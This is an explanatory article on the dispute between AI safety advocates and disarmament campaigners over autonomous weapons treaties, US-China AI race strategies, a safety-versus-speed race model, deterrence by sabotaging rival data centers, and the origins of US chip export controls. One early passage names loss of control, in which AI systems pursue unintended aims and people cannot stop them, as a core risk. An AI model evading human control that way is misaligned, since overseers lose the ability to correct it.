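# AI Safety Hawks and Disarmament Advocates: The Dispute over Arms Races, Chip Controls and Military AI

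## Who are the two communities, and where do they disagree?

Two communities want governments to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) but disagree about how to handle rivalry between states. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders, think tanks and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. The humanitarian disarmament movement seeks to ban or restrict weapons because they harm people, and since 2012 part of it has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

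Their approaches lead to different kinds of rules. A Washington think tank that fears advanced AI may urge the government to stop American firms from selling their best AI chips to China, so that the United States keeps its lead in computing power. Such a rule restricts China but not American developers. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for the treaty, wants every state, including the United States, to accept the same prohibitions. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), its briefing for governments, says the problem "will affect all states, and all must be part of the solution."

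### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, uses sensors and software to select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes the process in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radar signals. The weapon attacks when the readings fit a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the outline and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

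A weapon can meet this definition without AI. Landmines do, because they explode under anything heavy enough. So do the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. Armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and ships, in places where there are no civilians. Except for mines, which have no operator, the weapons are nearly always used with an operator who can step in. The ICRC worries that militaries are moving away from these practices just as drone swarms arrive and AI enters the process of choosing targets.

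The ICRC's definition excludes "decision support systems", in which software proposes whom or what to attack and a person decides. It also excludes weapons that only steer themselves, or that lock on to a target a person has already picked.

This distinction is harder to apply in war. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2025), a member of Stop Killer Robots, told a UN meeting about Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems that Israeli forces reportedly used to identify people to bomb. WILPF cited press reports that the humans involved spent a few seconds on each target and checked only whether the name was male. A person approved each attack, so these systems count as decision support. The definition does not settle whether a check of a few seconds amounts to a human choice.

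### The two-part treaty

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both seek a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, although "ban" is common shorthand for what campaigners want.

The legal case starts from a commander's duty to judge whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander using an ordinary weapon judges a particular attack, but the ICRC argues that one using an autonomous weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. A commander can do this for a gun that guards a ship on the open sea for an hour, but not for a drone that hunts vehicles over a town for a day. This is why the proposed rules limit area, time and type of target, which reduces the possible strikes to a number a person can assess.

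Stop Killer Robots bases its version on "meaningful human control". The campaign's *Our policies* explains that this requires users to understand the weapon and the setting well enough to predict what the weapon will do.

| | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Weapons whose workings and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain; weapons that target people | Weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, for example because nobody can limit where or how long they operate; weapons that target people, even under human control |
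| Regulate | Limits on types of target, duration, area and scale; use only where civilians are absent; human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off | Duties on design and use, so that users understand the weapon and the context |

The two proposals are nearly the same, but they give different reasons for banning the targeting of people. The ICRC's legal argument is that a person's status can change in the moments before a strike, as when a soldier surrenders, and that a sensor profile does not reliably account for such changes. Stop Killer Robots adds the moral argument that a machine which processes people as sensor data treats them as objects. Better sensors might one day weaken the legal argument, but they would not affect the moral one.

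Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can veto a meeting's agenda, the wording of its report, or the mandate needed to begin negotiations. Supporters of a strong text therefore have a reason to keep weakening it until the last objector gives way. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes diplomats doing this at the November 2026 conference, which ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

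The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so majority support is visible there. On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. But such a resolution does not require any state to give up a weapon. The CCW's consensus rule does not always prevent a ban, either. In 1995, its members agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies were widely using them.

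### Humanitarian disarmament

The movement behind the treaty proposal took shape in the campaign against landmines. Docherty's *Completing the Package* dates humanitarian disarmament from the 1997 convention that banned anti-personnel mines. It defines the movement by its aim of ending civilian suffering, whereas older disarmament efforts served what states saw as their security interests. The treaties reflect that aim by banning the weapon and, as Petrova's *Humanitarian Arms Control I* points out, by requiring states to clear contaminated land and assist victims.

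Arms control in the Cold War sense has a different aim. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes it as diplomacy that limits weapons to reduce instability and the risk of war. On that view, two rivals should limit a missile if it might tempt one of them to strike first. A humanitarian campaigner would judge the missile by what it does to the people near it. Many weapons fail both tests, but the difference affects who has a say. Arms control needs the states that own the weapons, while humanitarian disarmament gives a large role to survivors, private organizations and governments with small arsenals.

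The movement has also been willing to negotiate treaties without the big powers. CCW members had restricted landmines without banning them, so Canada and other willing governments negotiated the 1997 ban outside the CCW. Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (2023), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, traces the role of the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of private organizations, in that process from 2007. The treaty followed in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Campaigners hope that a ban will build a norm that restrains even the states outside it.

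Stop Killer Robots inherited people and methods from these efforts. According to its *About Us* page, it formed in October 2012 and has more than 300 member organizations working in over 75 countries. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the coalition until 2021, also chairs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Mines Action Canada, Norwegian People's Aid and the Dutch peace organization PAX sit with it on the steering committee.

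The coalition has an anti-militarist wing that objects to military power itself. It includes WILPF, which was founded in 1915 and opposes all war. In *WILPF Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), Ray Acheson of WILPF's disarmament program called autonomous weapons the product of an arms race driven by militarism and war profiteering. In *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Acheson asks states to prohibit all military use of AI, arguing that regulation cannot withstand the profits and power at stake. That ban would go well beyond the two-part treaty, which would leave armies free to use many autonomous weapons and every other kind of military AI.

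Not everyone in the coalition shares Acheson's view. PAX says it is not a pacifist organization. It has at times endorsed military involvement, and it is sympathetic to countries that supply Ukraine with arms against Russia's invasion. But it also criticizes hasty increases in defense budgets and warns against a new arms race. A member of this movement can therefore support a country's right to armed self-defense and still reject the idea that arms races bring security.

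### The AI safety community

Members of the AI safety community expect AI to become far more capable than it is now, perhaps better than people at almost all intellectual work. They worry chiefly about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and people cannot stop them, and about misuse, such as someone using AI to help build a biological weapon. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists both, together with accidents, as the serious risks that its grants address.

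Coefficient Giving is the community's main funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, when it announced the new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A 2026 digest of donors, *AI safety funder bulletin*, estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. The next-largest donor in 2025, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. The digest notes that its numbers are often best guesses, but Coefficient Giving would still be the largest donor even if they were off by a good deal.

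Both the money and many of the people have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists AI safety and the effective altruism community among the causes that received the couple's more than $4 billion, along with global health and animal rights. Effective altruists usually compare causes by how much is at stake, so a catastrophe that could end human civilization ranks high. Fujimoto and Benz complain that AI researchers often focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and that this may leave the nearer dangers of military AI inadequately addressed. But many AI researchers signed a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons.

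Members of the community fall roughly into three camps on China, and some belong partly to more than one.

The *lead* camp wants the United States, or a group of democracies, to reach very powerful AI first, partly to have time to make it safe. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another motive. It argues that a future under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might provide reasonable welfare for most people, but would probably forgo the much greater good that moral progress in a freer society could bring. This camp is hawkish in that it favors national strength and pressure on a rival over mutual restraint.

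The *deter* camp doubts that anyone could race to superintelligence undisturbed. Its best-known text is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, restates its case in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The argument is that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival alone were about to build superintelligence, and would therefore sabotage the attempt, perhaps first with cyberattacks on data centers and then, if necessary, with strikes on them or their power supply. Knowing this, each side should hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also calls for the United States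 to become more competitive in AI, a point of overlap with the first camp.

The *slow down* camp wants to delay the most powerful systems. Most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Even PauseAI, the campaign group that the essay treats as the most extreme, mainly asks for a treaty that China would sign too. The camp's critics often assume instead that it would have America stop alone. Of the three camps, this one is closest to the disarmament movement, at least in the kind of rule it seeks.

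The camps argue with each other in public. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to colleagues writing about China in ways that encourage readers to think in terms of conflict.

### Arms races and technology races

Much of the disagreement is about the *security dilemma*, an idea from international relations. A state takes steps to make itself safer, those steps make its rival feel less safe, and the rival's response leaves both worse off. Suppose two neighboring countries both want to avoid war, but one stations armed drones along its border to repel an invasion. The other cannot tell whether the drones are there to defend or to attack, so it buys drones of its own. The first country now faces a larger threat and buys more.

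States are in an *arms race* when they build up weapons against each other. A *technology race* is a broader contest to develop a technology first or best, whatever its uses. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in medicine and commerce as well as war, while a nuclear warhead is only a weapon. These scholars accept that a technology race in AI could include an arms race in its military uses.

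A race can be dangerous even without weapons. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can even raise the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

The two communities, and the factions inside them, disagree on these points:

- whether an American lead would buy time to make AI safe, or would push China to move faster;
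- whether limits on chip sales to China are a form of arms control, given that the United States accepts no matching limit;
- whether autonomous weapons deserve attention now, or matter less than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people;
- whether AI companies should work with armed forces, and on what terms;
- whether the United States and China are in a race at all, and whether calling it one makes a ban on autonomous weapons harder to get.

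## Why do some people who fear advanced AI want the United States to stay ahead?

Supporters of the lead strategy, the plan for the United States or its allies to reach very powerful AI first, fear two things. People could lose control of advanced AI, or an authoritarian government could keep control of it and use it to rule without limit. They think a large lead protects against both dangers. The argument goes like this:

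1. Very powerful AI may arrive soon and give its first owner a decisive advantage over every other state. This is an empirical claim about technology and war.
2. If the first owner were an authoritarian government, the result would be very bad and perhaps permanent. This combines a value judgment with a prediction about how such a government would behave.
3. A country far ahead of its rivals can slow down at dangerous moments and spend the time on safety, while a country barely ahead cannot. This is empirical twice over: extra time has to make AI safer, and the leader has to use it that way.
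4. So the United States and its allies should widen their lead. This follows only if some policy can widen the lead without making the rival more dangerous, which is also an empirical matter.

Apart from the judgment that authoritarian rule is bad, every claim in this argument is a prediction, so a reader can share all the supporters' values and still reject their conclusion.

The strategy of keeping a lead differs slightly from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a state races when its AI policy aims mainly to build AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids any rule that would slow its own developers. Under the lead strategy, the leader is supposed to accept some delay for the sake of safety, but if it never does, the strategy is no different from racing.

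### Decisive strategic advantage

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as an edge in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. AI might provide such an edge because it could do research. A state with millions of AI scientists could improve its weapons faster than anyone else. It could also have them design better AI, so that its lead kept growing.

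Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military case for a US lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He uses the Gulf War as his example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He thinks such a lead would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find submarines and missile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could disable them.

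The Gulf War supports only part of this. A technological gap did decide a conventional war, but unlike China, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, grants in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that nuclear deterrence may hold, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on it.

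People also disagree about how large a lead anyone could get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive, so a state would have to be many steps ahead to dominate. Followers can often catch up more cheaply than leaders can advance, by training their own systems on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Such theft would remove the extra time a lead is supposed to provide, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies will soon be able to keep out the best state hackers. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger, so he wants the government to help secure the labs.

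If a US lead of a few months in AI could end China's independence, China would have a strong reason to prevent that lead, by force if necessary. The United States would have less reason to hurry if no lead it could achieve would have that effect.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei set out a version of the strategy, which he calls an "entente strategy", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he credited the idea to a draft from RAND, an American think tank. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining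 adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest. Amodei hopes this could produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won.

He calls this his current guess. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) likewise urged the United States and its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. But the physicist Max Tegmark called the entente a delusion that would harm American security.

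The entente passage is about power between states. Amodei doubts that AI will favor democracy by itself, since it helps with propaganda and surveillance at least as much as with anything liberal, so he wants democracies to set the terms. He makes the safety argument more directly in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Denying China chips and chipmaking machines, he writes, would slow it for a few years and give democracies a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He thinks the buffer could last no longer than that because China will eventually make its own chips. The plan depends heavily on powerful AI arriving within those years, which he considers very likely.

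In the 2026 essay, Amodei also argues for arming democracies with AI and defends Anthropic's work with American and allied intelligence and defense agencies. He says democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He entirely rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

Amodei finds autonomous weapons harder to judge. He says they have legitimate uses and would probably be key to defending Taiwan, but he also imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army or follow every citizen around. An ordinary army needs thousands of people to carry out its orders, some of whom may refuse, while a drone army might need only a handful. This is what he means by too few "fingers on the button". He asks for great caution and new forms of oversight, perhaps by courts or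 legislatures, and would treat certain offensive uses as crimes against humanity.

Stop Killer Robots would go further and prohibit weapons that target people, no matter who owns them. Amodei worries mainly about who commands the weapons and whom they are used against. Both would oppose a drone swarm that hunts civilians, but they disagree about a democracy using autonomous drones against an invading army.

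The obvious objection to the buffer is that the leader might use it to build faster rather than more carefully. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and a company that uses its two extra years for testing may lose customers to one that does not. Amodei answers that once China is well behind, a common legal framework can govern the race within the democracies. But he also reports that American policymakers have largely rejected both his export controls and his proposed rules for companies, and in September 2026 he called for a slowdown. Without those rules, the lead gives companies time to be careful but does not make them use it that way. His reply still has some force against critics who would give up the lead, because a country with no lead would not have that time.

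How a country gets its lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that when development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. A state that gets ahead by accelerating loses this research time, while one that slows its rival does not, at least directly. The 2024 entente included both "scaling quickly" and blocking access to chips, while the safety argument of 2026 relies on blocking access.

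### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Aschenbrenner's version is more urgent. He fears a dictator with millions of robotic police that never disobey and AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty. Past dictatorships fell to coups, revolts or defeat in war, and superintelligence might remove nearly all of those threats. He admits he does not know what China's leaders intend. He defends democracy less for having the right values than for its ability to notice mistakes and change course, which a permanent dictatorship would destroy.

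He compares a lead of two months with one of two years. With two months, the United States would rush through the period when AI systems start building better AI systems, for fear that China was doing the same. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point or by moving a large share of its computing power from improving AI's capabilities to *alignment*, the work of making AI act as its designers intend.

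Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty with China to slow AI development together would be too easy to break. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could overturn the balance by secretly building more. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a country could overturn it by secretly building a few dozen. He thinks an AI treaty would be similarly unstable, because a few months of cheating might bring complete dominance.

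Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this reasoning as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. They give each side 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They oppose racing and think a mutual race is so dangerous that it deserves only 1 point. That is still more than 0, so a government that was certain its rival would race could still prefer to race. Their case against racing depends heavily on the further claim that one country's choice affects whether the other races.

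Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

The problem arises before the deal is made. China would have to trust a promise from a country about to become strong enough to break it, and it might prefer to attack while it still could. Aschenbrenner writes that the incentive for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least initially, and he means the offer partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. He argues that a country certain to lose has no better option than to bargain. That works if the losing side can no longer do serious damage, but China could do so with its nuclear weapons unless the United States had already found a way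 to disable them. Trying to find a way would be the most alarming part of the race.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the essay helps create the dangerous world it describes by presenting AI as a national security contest. The essay's plan also needs a good deal of cooperation from politicians. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that the United States has loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner expected tighter security.

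### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the trade-off between safety and speed. The model helps show what the strategy of staying ahead assumes.

Two teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

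A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the other team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The rival compares two payoffs:

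- If it overtakes the leader, it gets about *s* − Δ, the chance that its less careful project succeeds.
- If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to the rival.

So the rival overtakes when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *s*.

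This matches the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, who also explain that, at that level of safety, the rival does not think winning is worth the extra risk. When they draw two teams' capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum µ smaller than *e*, the average chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(3*e*). Substituting the average gap between the two capabilities, µ/3, for Δ gives the same result.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The rival would get 0.3 from overtaking and the same from staying behind (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut corners. If the leader tried for a safety of 0.7, the rival could get nearly 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.35 by staying behind, so it would overtake.

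Suppose the leader now denies its rival some vital technology. This widens the lead, but it may also make the rival more hostile.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any policy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Denial that causes great hostility | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Denial that causes a little hostility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
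| Better relations, same lead | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |

Whether safety rises or falls depends on whether the lead or enmity grows by the larger proportion. In the second row, the lead grows by a third but enmity grows by 60 percent, so safety falls. The policy would leave safety unchanged if enmity rose only to about 0.67. A hawk can use the model to argue for a lead so large that hostility hardly matters, since a lead of 1 makes the leader completely safe at any enmity the model allows. A dove can point out that cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.3 would also bring complete safety without changing the lead. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity for the United States and China, so the model cannot settle the argument.

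In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, both teams have the same level of enmity, but the leader's safety depends only on the rival's, meaning how much the rival would mind losing. Of the two sides' enmity, then, American distrust of China matters only if it changes what China expects from an American victory. Amodei's proposed incentives and Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would lower the rival's enmity, if the rival believed them. Military superiority and an "eternal 1991" would probably raise it, at least for the Chinese leadership.

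The other point is that Δ is the gap between the leader and the runner-up, whoever that is. If an American company's closest competitor is another American company, holding back China may not change Δ. This is the same objection as the one about using the lead to go faster, and it makes Amodei's legal framework for companies essential to his plan.

The model leaves out a great deal, including theft and war between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues say that a fuller version could include uncertain capabilities, unequal enmities and a race that unfolds over time. Capabilities in the model are assigned at random, not set by policy, so treating chip denial as a change in Δ and *e* goes beyond their paper. The model also counts an AI that works safely as a success even if its owner uses it to oppress people, and it reflects that harm only in the loser's enmity.

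More knowledge can also make disaster more likely. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when neither team knows either team's capability and 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities. A team that can see its rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. In the real world, though, secrecy would also make it harder to check an agreement or notice a secret project.

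### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the outcome of such a race would depend on sabotage. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such a bid for an American monopoly because satellites would detect the facility, missiles could reach it, and China would not wait for an American victory that might end its independence or an American accident that might kill everyone.

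They expect sabotage to start well short of open attacks on data centers. Spies would first learn what a project is doing. Hackers or insiders would then spoil a training run without anyone noticing, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear program. If even open attacks failed, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Such attacks are hard to defend against. Building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long, total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

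Hendrycks and colleagues think the result could be a stalemate that delays superintelligence. People who want to slow AI development want a similar outcome, but they would prefer a treaty to the threats this stalemate depends on.

The strongest objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability the way states count missiles, and that tests of it are often wrong. A training run that one government considers routine might look to another like a bid for world domination. Secret cyberattacks are a further danger, because a country might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems.

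Hendrycks and colleagues propose several safeguards against escalation. States should make clear in advance which actions would bring which response. They should also put large data centers far from cities and improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need to bomb anything. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a site follows the rules, would help distinguish a superintelligence project from an ordinary chatbot service. States should also agree not to fortify data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

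These measures would probably reduce the risk, but inspections and a promise not to fortify data centers amount to arms control, which weakens the claim that deterrence needs no long negotiations. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it, yet their own plan needs some of the same verification. They would likely answer that the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to let inspectors in, while a promise alone does not. They also like cyberattacks that pass for ordinary technical failures, but a government that mistakes an attack for a software bug learns nothing from it and may try again. For deterrence to work, rivals would have to know of the general threat even when they missed a particular attack.

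The restraint applies to bids for superintelligence, not to weapons in general. Hendrycks and colleagues say adopting AI-enabled weapons is increasingly essential for military strength, and they want the United States to manufacture its own drones. But they list "meaningful human control" over AI-assisted military command as a hard problem that needs continuing work. Stop Killer Robots uses the same phrase for a legal requirement on weapons that every state would have to accept.

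## How much did the AI safety community shape American policy toward China?

In October 2022, the Biden administration stopped sales to China of the chips best suited to advanced AI and of many machines used to make them. Several officials who designed these controls came from a think tank that got almost all its funding from the AI safety community's largest funder. The evidence suggests that a small network contributed much of the idea and much of the effort behind it, but the president they worked for wanted the policy and the Pentagon had its own reasons to support it. Critics on the left and right go beyond this evidence when they conclude that effective altruists were steering American policy.

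### Where the controls came from

The first Trump administration created the legal tools. In 2019, it required companies to get a license to sell American technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm. Suppliers avoided the rule by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 the government extended it to foreign goods made with American technology. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how two groups outside the administration then proposed using such tools to preserve America's lead in AI.

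The 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving funds, notes that the report also called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, which had little to do with safety.

The other was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers wrote several reports urging the United States and its allies to control the flow of chips and chipmaking machines. One of them, Saif Khan, made a related case with Carrick Flynn in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (April 2020), which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites.

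By 2021, people from both groups were working in the White House. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) gives the fullest account of what they did there, drawing on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. Buchanan gave his own account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

| Official | Earlier work | Documented part in the controls |
|---|---|---|
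| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET; studied existential risk at Oxford | Oversaw technology policy at the White House until June 2022; hired Buchanan |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | Ran the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC); won the cooperation of several departments |
| Chris McGuire | Director of research at the NSCAI, on loan from the State Department | Worked with Chhabra to find weak points in China's chip supply and legal ways to use them |
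| Ben Buchanan | CSET, where he studied AI and cyber operations | Pressed for the most aggressive version |
| Saif Khan | CSET, where he wrote on chip controls | Belonged to the small White House group that promoted the policy |

Chivvis and Hsia show that this group still had much to do to get its way. Senior officials approved a technology strategy paper by the summer of 2021, and a plan for the controls was ready late that year. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy sided with the NSC. The Treasury was the most vocal opponent. Its officials expected China to catch up anyway and thought the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. The Commerce Department was also reluctant to go as far as the NSC wanted.

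President Biden backed the NSC. According to The Wire China, he wanted the chip controls kept narrow, but on the broader technological competition with China he told his staff to "go for the jugular." In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises, which made officials more willing to act.

These accounts rely heavily on people describing their own achievements, a weakness that Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge. But Treasury officials, who lost the argument, also describe a real dispute inside the government. Their account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the White House simply adopted a think tank's policy.

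### Did fear of AGI drive the policy?

Chivvis and Hsia report that Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to AGI. Buchanan says that the policy made sense without assumptions about AGI, because the same chips help with nuclear weapons design and codebreaking. He says the administration used such reasons to justify it. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have had a sufficient public reason and a more ambitious private one. Officials' memories of 2021 may also have changed, since ChatGPT came out a month after the controls and they now know what followed.

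If Buchanan is right, people with no interest in AI safety could have supported the controls, and many did. Republicans in Congress wanted them tougher. The Pentagon worried that China's military was catching up.

The network added a conviction about the importance of computing power. Buchanan traces his own to 2020 research on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic, which showed that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant and critic of the controls, gives a longer history in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that AI safety researchers first thought of restricting computing hardware as a way to prevent misuse by anyone, and that their focus narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022.

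Without this network, Washington would probably still have restricted some chip technology, given what Trump had already done to Huawei. But it might not have acted before ChatGPT's release or cut off the best AI chips altogether. An industry analyst told The Wire China that cutting off those chips was one of the biggest surprises. The network probably had a large influence on the timing and target of the restrictions, but little on the general turn against China.

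### What the grants bought

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Documents the newspaper obtained show that Matheny hired Buchanan under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month for his White House work. Buchanan says he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

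The newspaper concedes that ties to CSET do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. The money probably mattered because it gave people who already held certain ideas several years to develop them in detail. A new administration then needed people who had done that work.

In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, made a different accusation, that AI companies were using borrowed staff to shape policy from the inside and hurt their competitors. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was indeed a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. But the chip controls are a poor example of this, because Anthropic had no product on the market when officials wrote them, and the company with the most to lose, Nvidia, was American.

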